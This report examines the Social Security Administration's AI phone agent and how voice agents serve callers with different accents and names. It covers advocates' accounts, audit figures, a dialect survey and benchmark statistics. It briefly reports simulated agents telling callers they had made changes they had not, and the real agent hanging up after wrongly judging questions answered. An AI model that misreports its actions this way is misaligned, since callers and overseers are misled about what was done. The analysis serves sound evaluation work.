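The US Social Security Administration pays retirement, disability and other benefits to about 74 million people. In April 2025 it put an AI agent on its national phone line, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The agent asks callers how it can help and can answer 74 common questions. Callers with complicated questions can try to reach a person by saying "agent". If the system misrecognises a request, it may give the wrong answer or delay the caller's transfer to a person.

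#### What callers and advocates report

KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former agency employee, who asked on his son's behalf how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The agent kept giving him canned answers to other questions and did not respond when he pressed a key. It eventually malfunctioned and put him through to a person.

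AARP made about 25 test calls, which it describes as unscientific. On some, the agent could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On one, the caller asked how to estimate a benefit and got a general recommendation to visit the website, but got a relevant answer after repeating the question word for word.

A client of Community Legal Services of Philadelphia wanted to know whether the agency had processed a request about an overpayment. The agent responded with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships.

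In some of these failures, the agent may have recognized the caller's words correctly but had no suitable answer. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on a similar agent but wanted to clean up its underlying policy information before releasing it. A recording and transcript of each call would show whether the agent got the words wrong or lacked an answer, but none of these reports includes both.

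The most systematic account comes from people who call the agency as part of their jobs. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. All of them had trouble with the new phone system, a category that covers the AI agent, automatic rerouting and dropped calls. They reported that the agent often misinterpreted callers. One lawyer said that "if you can't tell the AI the right words", you can't reach a person. After a few weeks, many had learned which keyword to repeat until the agent transferred them.

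Interview respondents thought that the agency's changes as a whole caused the most difficulty for several groups, including people with little internet access, people in unstable housing and people with psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities. Savin and colleagues recommend letting callers with communication disabilities bypass the AI agent.

But the interviews were with advocates rather than beneficiaries, and recruitment was mainly through advocates' mailing lists. Savin and colleagues point out that people who call alone may fare worse, since advocates call often and can learn the keywords. Advocates also handle difficult cases that a list of common answers was unlikely to resolve.

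#### What the agency reports

The agency considers the agent a success. In July 2025, it announced that the agent was handling nearly 41% of calls. In *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), published in October, the agency says that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls and that the average time to answer fell from 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal year 2026.

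At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Social Security Administration's independent auditor, the Office of the Inspector General, examined the agency's phone figures for fiscal year 2025. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) confirms that the published figures were accurate and that service improved. The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before.

The Social Security Administration (2025) presented this as a vindication. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) concluded instead that true waits were more than three times as long as the agency had claimed. Both can cite the audit because the average time to answer counts callers who accept a callback as waiting zero minutes. That average was 7 minutes in September 2025, but callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on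 average, and those who chose a callback waited just over an hour.

According to the audit, the AI agent was only one reason for the improvement. The new phone system could also hold more calls, and in July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national line. The average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

About 25 million calls ended without service during the year. That total includes hang-ups while waiting for a person, failed callbacks and busy lines, so it does not measure how many people gave up on the AI agent.

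#### What the figures leave out

A call "handled" by automation may not have solved the caller's problem. Callers who speak with an employee can take a survey, and 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated service aren't offered that survey. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but that is of little use to people who phone because they can't get online.

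The audit's findings do not break down any outcome by accent, language or disability. The phone figures in the agency's October 2026 statement are averages and totals for all callers, so they cannot show whether the AI agent serves some groups worse than others. The advocates' accounts cannot show this either, because they contain no rates.

The agency has some of the data needed to compare callers by language. According to AARP, which cites agency data, 474,219 people who applied for benefits in fiscal year 2025 preferred Spanish, and about 9.2 million preferred English. If the agency linked calls to these records, it could compare how often each group got an answer, asked for a person or hung up. Comparing callers by accent would be harder, because people who list English as their preferred language speak it with many accents.

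Language also affects whether callers can get help from a person. In *Spotlight on Interpreter Services* (2025), the Social Security Administration promises free interpreters by phone and tells Spanish speakers to press 2. Warren told KFF Health News that the AI agent had made it nearly impossible for people who need a sign-language interpreter or translator to get help. The agency did not answer the outlet's questions, but a spokesperson later told AARP that the agency planned to support more languages.

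#### Compared with waiting for a person

Judging the agent fairly requires comparing it with the service callers would otherwise get. In January 2025, before the agent was introduced, callers who stayed on hold waited an average of an hour and 40 minutes. Automated services are also generally available day and night, while employees answer only on weekdays until 7 p.m.

Even callers whose speech the agent never recognises could benefit if it answers enough other people's questions to shorten the queue. Suppose such a caller wastes three minutes with the agent and then waits 19 minutes for a person, the wait in September 2025, rather than 51 minutes, the wait in October 2024. The caller reaches a person 29 minutes sooner, although callers whose questions the agent answers gain more because they never have to queue. The extra staff account for part of the shorter wait. The caller gains nothing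 if the agent never transfers the call. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services, told AARP that the agent had cut off some clients after classifying their questions as answered.

Dama also said the agent had improved dramatically since its launch. Some advocates in the study by Savin and colleagues praised the callback option, and others found the agent manageable once they knew how to get past it.

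Other complaints concern the agency's staff and procedures. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), from the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates, describes a May 2026 survey of 187 advocates. Nearly half rarely or never resolved a client's issue with a single contact. Many of their difficulties began after they reached an employee, who often worked at the wrong office and could not help. A caller who gets past the AI agent may therefore still not get the problem solved.

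To measure the agent's own effect, the agency could randomly send some callers to the agent and others straight to the queue for a person. For each group of speakers, it could then compare how many callers on each route got what they called for and how long it took.

### A survey at four sites

Speakers can also describe how repeated recognition errors affect them. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana, in Miami Beach and in Tucson between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and analysed responses from the 215 who belonged to the communities under study and had answered nearly all the questions. These communities included Black Americans, French Creole speakers, Caribbean Latinos and Native Americans. The participants described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects and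 regularly used voice technology.

Overall, 115 participants (53.5%) reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as one of their difficulties with the technology. Participants could choose several answers. The table gives the results by site.

| Answer | Atlanta (86) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All (215) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt excluded | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% | 53% |
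| System took words out of context | 37% | 48% | 70% | 76% | 51% |
| Repeat the words | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Imitate the assistant | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% | 27% |
| Ask another person | 10% | 21% | 37% | 36% | 22% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% | 50% |

The questionnaire offered more detailed options at the three sites other than Atlanta. At those sites, 73% of participants spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 69% completed the task by hand. In Atlanta, 58% changed the way they spoke, for example by switching to another dialect. A Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, Apple's assistant, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

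Another Gulf Coast participant said that Siri did not recognise most of the names with Black cultural roots in their contacts, so it called the wrong people. Recognition errors can therefore affect the names of the people a user is trying to call, as well as the user's own name.

Many participants blamed themselves even when they knew the technology was at fault. One in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Tucson participant described always wondering what they had done wrong, while knowing it wasn't their fault. An agent can make callers feel this way even if it eventually completes their task.

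The survey measured people's experiences, not recognition accuracy, so respondents who felt excluded did not necessarily face a higher error rate. It also had no comparison group, and people with mainstream accents repeat themselves to voice assistants too, so the 83% figure doesn't show how much of the repetition comes from dialect.

Comparisons between sites are uncertain too. Only 25 people took part in Tucson, so the 72% there represents 18 people. Recruitment also differed between sites, with Atlanta's participants coming partly from a conference of Black engineers and Miami Beach's from a university. Many of the examples concern assistants on phones and smart speakers. People can easily switch from these to a keyboard, but they may have no alternative to an agency's phone line.

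Liang and Wassink interpret the share who stopped using the technology as people who had given it up completely, but the question asked what people do when a system fails, and participants had to use voice technology regularly. Some may have meant that they gave up on that occasion, or that they dropped one product and kept another. People who had abandoned voice technology altogether would not have qualified, so the survey may miss those the technology served worst.

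### Why call logs understate the problem

An organisation that runs a voice agent has records of every call, but callers respond to recognition errors in ways that keep those errors out of the records. The records are therefore not necessarily better evidence than a survey.

Callers who imitate the assistant or put on a different voice may get a correct transcript. The log then shows accurate recognition, but not that the caller had to alter their speech to get it. If a caller asks a relative to speak instead, the log may record the relative's speech under the caller's account. An audit that groups calls by account holder would then count the system's failure to recognise the caller as a success.

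People who give up on an agent stop appearing in its logs. Suppose 1,000 people from one group call an agent in January, and the recogniser always understands 800 of them and never understands the other 200. The log shows a success rate of 80%. Before the February calls, 100 of the 200 give up and 50 find someone else to speak for them. The agent now receives 900 calls and completes 850, a success rate of 94%, even though the recogniser has not improved and the same 200 people still cannot use it with their own voice.

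D.K.'s transfer at Intuit would have had the same effect. Once she answered customers only in writing, the script-monitoring software had no more of her calls to score wrongly, so its average accuracy could rise without any improvement in how it handled her speech.

The definition of success can also hide failures. If an agent wrongly decides that it has answered a question and hangs up, as Dama's clients experienced, the log may list the call as handled by automation. The record is also misleading when an advocate says only a keyword until a person answers, because the recogniser transcribed every word correctly even though the caller had given up on explaining the problem to it.

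The Social Security Administration found that it had been counting its automated system's responses instead of calls, so one caller who received several answers could count several times. It corrected the method in April 2025. The old method may partly explain why the audit reports an average of almost 2.9 million automated calls a month for the fiscal year, while AARP, using the agency's public data, reports 1.6 million for September.

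The agency told its auditor that it routinely reviews call transcripts to find problems. Such a review can catch an answer that doesn't fit the question, but it is less likely to catch a plausible wrong word, because an automatic transcript contains only the recogniser's output. A reviewer who reads "Novak" has no reason to suspect that the caller said "Kovacs" without listening to the recording. Some hospitals have people double-check automatic transcripts of doctors' visits, according to Axios, and the same limit applies if they check only the text.

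A log that counts attempts can also overstate the share of callers who fail. If each of the 200 misunderstood callers in the example tried three times in January, the log would contain 800 successful attempts and 600 failed ones. The failure rate per attempt would be 43%, although only 20% of callers failed. Callers also hang up for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as finding the answer online. An organisation therefore has to follow callers over time and find out why they left, because counts of errors or hang-ups don't show this.

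Recordings of people making the same request in their everyday speech would show how much callers had been adapting their speech. In the survey, 75.5% of participants were willing to provide voice samples to improve recognition, and another 18% might have been. One Atlanta participant, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" when the technology failed, offered to help but expected to be paid.

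## Where component tests and whole-call tests agree and disagree

A company can look for unequal treatment by testing its recogniser, or by running complete calls and checking the records afterwards. Component tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they are enough only if they predict which callers' calls will fail.

### Entity accuracy as a predictor

Bogavelli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between key-entity accuracy and task completion across seven cascades, which is the best evidence for component tests. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.6 would make entity accuracy a useful guide for choosing a cascade.

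The correlation does not show that entity accuracy predicts gaps between groups of callers, because all the systems were tested with the same standard voice. Suppose one cascade gets 80% of key entities right for everybody, while another gets 90% right for half its callers and 70% for the rest. Both have an overall entity accuracy of 80%, but only the second is likely to fail one group more often.

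The published results also allow a rough check of whether better systems have smaller gaps. Across the seven cascades, those that completed a larger share of tasks with the standard voice tended to lose less from the French accent (correlation about 0.8). The two cascades with Scribe and Parakeet account for nearly all of this correlation. Among the other five, which completed 34% to 61% of tasks, it is only about 0.1.

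A more direct test would be whether the cascades whose entity accuracy fell most with the accent also had the largest drops in task completion. Bogavelli and colleagues measured both changes, but their figure of 0.93 is based on overall levels of entity accuracy and task completion.

Their entity score also combines names with codes, dates and other details, so a recogniser could score well while doing badly on names. An AI judge checks whether each entity matches in meaning and doesn't require the exact spelling, so it could accept "Stephen" for "Steven" even though an account search that needs an exact match would fail. This would matter most for callers whose names have several accepted spellings.

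### Failures that appear only in whole calls

Simulated calls have revealed failures that no recogniser test could detect. Agents went silent after callers spelled their names, read codes back wrongly, and told callers they had made changes when they had not.

Accents can also affect how an agent behaves later in a call. With the French accent, the hybrid system built on Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for moving the conversation forward and 0.14 lower for faithfulness, which means keeping to its instructions, its tool results and the caller's words. Three cascades scored significantly higher on faithfulness with the accent, by 0.06 to 0.11, although their task completion rates fell by 12 to 18 points. As with policy violations, early failures may explain the higher scores.

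The scoring method offers another explanation. Bogavelli and colleagues judge a cascade's language model against the transcript it received, but hybrid and speech-to-speech systems against the words the caller intended. If a recogniser writes "Novak" for "Kovacs", a cascade's language model can search for Novak and still count as faithful, while a hybrid that makes the same search does not. Task completion is the better measure for comparing accents across designs because it depends only on the final database.

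AI judges also add some uncertainty. When Baali and Raj had a second model re-read every transcript, it agreed with the original judge on 82% of decisions about whether the agent had achieved the caller's goal, but on only 68% of decisions about whether the agent had gone back to a detail the caller had corrected. A gap of a few points between groups could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

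### What the benchmarks leave out

Three benchmarks run complete calls and report results for different voices.

| | τ-Voice | EVA-Bench | Inquesto Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers' voices | Synthetic | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Accents tested | Five mixed voices, four of them non-American | One French-accented voice | American and British |
| Language | English | English | English |
| Size of the comparison | 114 tasks per run | 90 scenarios, three calls each | 75 to 81 calls per group |
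| Main results by origin of caller's name | No | No | No |

The missing comparison by name is a serious gap because names are among the words that recognisers get wrong most unequally. Morla and colleagues compared names in written profiles rather than speech. The San Francisco street-name study compared speakers, but it didn't include an agent that acted on what they said.

τ-Voice's shop already has customers with names of many origins, such as Mei Patel, so researchers could sort its existing results by name. This would be only a first look, because each name belongs to a particular task. If Patel's calls failed more often, the cause could be her name or the four database changes her task requires. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same task to customers with different names.

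The simulated callers are also more persistent than many real ones. In τ-Voice, they will repeat details once or twice, and they hang up if the agent stays silent after they check in twice. EVA-Bench's standard caller is curt and shows frustration at delays. The benchmark can also simulate impatient, elderly or forgetful callers, but it cannot combine these traits with an accent because each character has its own voice. Its published results therefore don't show how often an impatient caller with an accent would give up.

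#### A survey of current practice

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviews 136 works published up to October 2, 2026. Only 13 of the 91 evaluations it classifies check the state of an outside system or the actions an agent carried out. Of the 21 benchmarks that test whether an agent achieves a practical result, five use recorded human speech. Only one of those five, Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, runs the agent's tool calls, and these return prepared answers, so none of the 21 combines recorded human speech with a check of a final database.

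These counts are approximate. An AI assistant drafted many of the classifications, and one author accepted them. A paper counts as having a feature only if it explicitly states that it does.

The survey also reports that NemotronLabs VoiceChat, a speech-to-speech model, scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools but got both the tools and all their details exactly right only 33.0% of the time. Choosing the right tool but entering the wrong surname would count as a success only on the first measure.

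Newer work covers more languages and speakers. According to Negi and colleagues, *τ-Multilingual* extends the τ-Voice approach to five languages besides English and finds different patterns of failure in each. The HEAR benchmark uses 87,000 recordings from 843 people to test audio language models for demographic bias, but it doesn't test complete calls.

Negi and colleagues propose a reporting standard under which developers would state the language, accent and noise conditions behind each result. They applied it to 13 published reports, and none complied. They note that it is not a fairness framework. A developer could follow it fully by naming the accents tested, without comparing how well the agent served each group.

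### Conflicting results for GPT-Realtime-1.5

Whole-call tests can also disagree with each other. In τ-Voice, the task completion rate of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 fell 11 percentage points with accents. In EVA-Bench, it rose 4 points with the French accent, which was not a significant change. The model's starting rates were similar, 71% and 74%, so its rate could have fallen by about as much in either test.

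#### Chance

The drop in τ-Voice is 13 tasks, from 81 of 114 to 68. If the two sets of calls were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 24. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because both sets used the same tasks.

Ray and colleagues report an average of 67.5% for two runs without added difficulties. One run scored 71%, so the other must have completed about 73 tasks, or 64%, a difference of 7 points under identical conditions. The loss from accents is 11 points when measured from the higher score and 8 points when measured from the average.

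EVA-Bench gives a more precise estimate because it repeats each scenario. The variation between repeated calls gives an interval for GPT-Realtime-1.5 from roughly no change to a gain of 9 points. The interval would be wider if the accent mattered much more in some scenarios than in others. The 12-point difference between a loss of 8 points in one test and a gain of 4 in the other is at the edge of what chance would normally produce.

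#### Accents, voices and sound quality

The two tests share few accents. τ-Voice has one speaker with a French accent, a man from Senegal. If its five voices shared the tasks equally and his accent did no harm, the other four would have lost an average of about 14 points. Separate results for each voice could test this, but each would cover only about 23 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

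In the EVA-Bench paper, Bogavelli and colleagues criticise τ-Voice for changing the caller's persona along with the accent. The change in persona affects the caller's sound and mood more than the words. Ray and colleagues tell all callers to be brief, but they also send each persona's description to the speech program. One description asks for a voice that seems far away, and another asks for faint room noise.

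Poor sound could explain much of the conflict. GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 9 points in EVA-Bench when the French accent was combined with café noise, which is close to its loss in τ-Voice. τ-Voice also lacks EVA-Bench's check on the callers' speech, so if an accented voice garbled a name, the error would count against the agent.

#### Tasks

Ray and colleagues tested accents separately only on the shop tasks, their main set, which they chose because it relies heavily on names, email addresses, order numbers and postal addresses. EVA-Bench's scenarios also rely on names and codes, but in other settings, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Telephone compression probably doesn't explain it, because both benchmarks convert the caller's voice to a telephone format.

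The most likely explanation is a combination of chance and voices that were harder to understand than EVA-Bench's French-accented one. This could be tested fairly cheaply, because EVA-Bench already includes Indian, Chinese and Spanish accents, although its published results cover only French. If GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost about 10 points with the Indian and Chinese voices on the same 90 scenarios, the choice of accents would explain most of the conflict. If it lost nothing, the tasks, the sound quality or chance would be more likely explanations. Until this is tested, neither result is enough for a company to conclude that the model handles accents well or badly in general.

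### How many calls a comparison needs

Suppose an agent completes 60% of calls for one group and 50% for another. The number of independent calls needed per group to detect this difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 60% and 50%, n is about 385. A 20-point difference, between 60% and 40%, needs only 95 calls per group, but a 5-point difference, between 60% and 55%, needs about 1,531.

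Baali and Raj's study has 75 to 81 calls per group. With so few, a test would detect a difference between 60% and 50% only about one time in four, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that an agent treats groups equally.

Repeating a call in the same scenario gives less information than making a call in a new one, because an agent that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. In EVA-Bench, differences between scenarios account for about 30% of the variation in task completion. At that level, three calls in one scenario give about as much information as 1.9 independent calls, so a test that needs 385 independent calls per group would need about 616 if it made three calls per scenario.

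Using the same scenarios for both groups has the opposite effect, because differences in difficulty between scenarios cancel out. With one call per group in each scenario, about 270 scenarios would be enough.

Neither calculation makes up for having too few speakers, since 385 calls with one synthetic voice reveal little about other people with the same accent. Herron and colleagues' rule of about 35 speakers per group was for word error rates, but it is a sensible starting point here too.

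### The worst of several groups

Baali and Raj report the success rate of the worst-served group. This helps find hidden problems, but it exaggerates differences when there are few calls. Even if an agent treats everyone equally, some group will come last by chance, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of groups.

Morla and colleagues calculated how quickly it grows when scores follow a bell curve. The table gives their factors and applies them to an agent that completes 35% of calls for every group, with 78 calls per group.

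| Number of groups | Gap relative to two groups | Average gap by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 6 points |
| 3 | 1.50 | 9 points |
| 4 | 1.82 | 11 points |
| 6 | 2.25 | 14 points |
| 10 | 2.73 | 17 points |

Baali and Raj compared four groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 12 or 13 points at each waiting time, barely more than the 11 points expected by chance.

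Their largest shortfall from the reference voice was 15.3 points, with Llama-3.1-8B. This was the largest of 39 comparisons, three in each of 13 configurations. If there were no real differences between the groups, the largest gap would still typically be about 15 points. The changes in the order of the groups between configurations are therefore weak evidence that whole-call tests reveal gaps a recogniser test would miss.

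Averaged over all 13 configurations, the success rate was 23% for the American man's voice, 26% for the American woman's, 27% for the British woman's and 28% for the British man's. The American man's voice came last often enough to justify a follow-up with more speakers, but the gap between the highest and lowest averages is only 5 points. The configurations share the same voices, scenarios and recogniser, so their results are not independent.

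Morla and colleagues found the problem in their own work. In an earlier draft, they divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as evidence of substantial bias, although a ratio of 2.25 would be expected with no bias. They now compare the spread across six groups with the spread that six repeated runs would produce.

They also use a test that doesn't assume a particular pattern of chance variation. For a phone agent, a researcher would shuffle the group labels on the calls within each scenario, then recalculate each group's average success rate across all scenarios. After thousands of shuffles, the researcher would count how often the gap between these averages was at least as large as the original gap. The test has to compare averages across scenarios because the gap between the best and worst call within a scenario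 stays the same however the labels are shuffled.

### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would use recorded human speakers, vary accent and customer name independently, and check the final state of the database. Each speaker would play some customers whose names are common in recognisers' training data and some whose names are rare in it. The customers would have the same orders and make the same requests, so that only the name differed.

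Callers in such a test have to answer the agent's questions. Each speaker could therefore record phrases in advance, such as requests, names, spelled letters, numbers, confirmations and corrections, and a program could choose which to play. Speakers should record each name several times, because people never repeat a name in exactly the same way. Negi and colleagues recommend a similar method, which is to replay recorded requests to an agent and check the resulting state.

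The researchers would then run every task twice, once with the recogniser's transcript and once with the reference transcript at every turn. Both transcripts should write numbers and spelled letters in the same format, so that formatting differences don't count as recognition errors.

In this invented example, group B has an accent that the recogniser handles less well.

| Speakers | Names | Success with reference transcript | Success with recogniser's transcript | Loss in points |
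|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Common | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| Group A | Rare | 88% | 74% | 14 |
| Group B | Common | 86% | 76% | 10 |
| Group B | Rare | 86% | 56% | 30 |

If group A's callers usually have common names and group B's usually have rare ones, the company sees success rates of 84% and 56%, a gap of 28 points. With the reference transcript, the gap is 2 points. Recognition errors account for 26 of the 28 points, and the remaining 2 come from something else, such as how the language model responds to the callers' wording.

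The table also splits the 26-point gap into three parts. Group B's accent accounts for 6 points when the names are common. Rare names account for 10 points among group A's speakers. The other 10 points arise only when the accent and a rare name occur together. A company that tested accents only with common names, and rare names only with group A's speakers, would expect a 16-point gap from recognition and miss those 10 points.

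With 40 speakers per group and ten calls per speaker for each kind of name, each row would have 400 calls. If the calls were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the 26-point effect of recognition and about 11 points for the 10-point combined effect. The test would clearly detect the first effect but not the second. Using the same tasks throughout would reduce the margins, while similarities between calls by the same speaker would increase them.

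The part of the gap due to recognition also depends on how the agent handles errors. If the agent asked for a spelling and used it correctly, the 26 points would shrink even with the same recogniser. The part that remains with the reference transcript can favour the group that the recogniser serves worse. If group B did 2 points better than group A with correct transcripts, recognition would add 30 points to the gap and the language model would offset 2, leaving the same 28-point gap.

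### A different comparison for speech-to-speech systems

The comparison works for a cascade because researchers can replace its transcript. Xu and colleagues point out that some speech-to-speech models, such as Moshi, produce text alongside the sound, which makes their processing a little easier to follow. But this text does not show everything that leads to an action, and replacing it may not change what the model does.

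Researchers could give the model the caller's words as text instead of sound, but this would remove the accent, tone of voice and timing problems along with the recognition errors. To help separate these effects, they could add a third version of each call, in which the model receives both the recording and its reference transcript. Suppose the gap between two groups is 20 points with the recording alone, 8 with both, and 3 with text alone. Recognition errors would then account for about 12 points, the caller's voice and the timing of the call for about 5, and the words themselves or the name for the last 3.

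These figures would be reliable only if the model used the transcript even when it had recognised something different in the recording. Researchers could check this by pairing a clear recording of "Kovacs" with a transcript that reads "Novak" and seeing which name the model uses in its account search.
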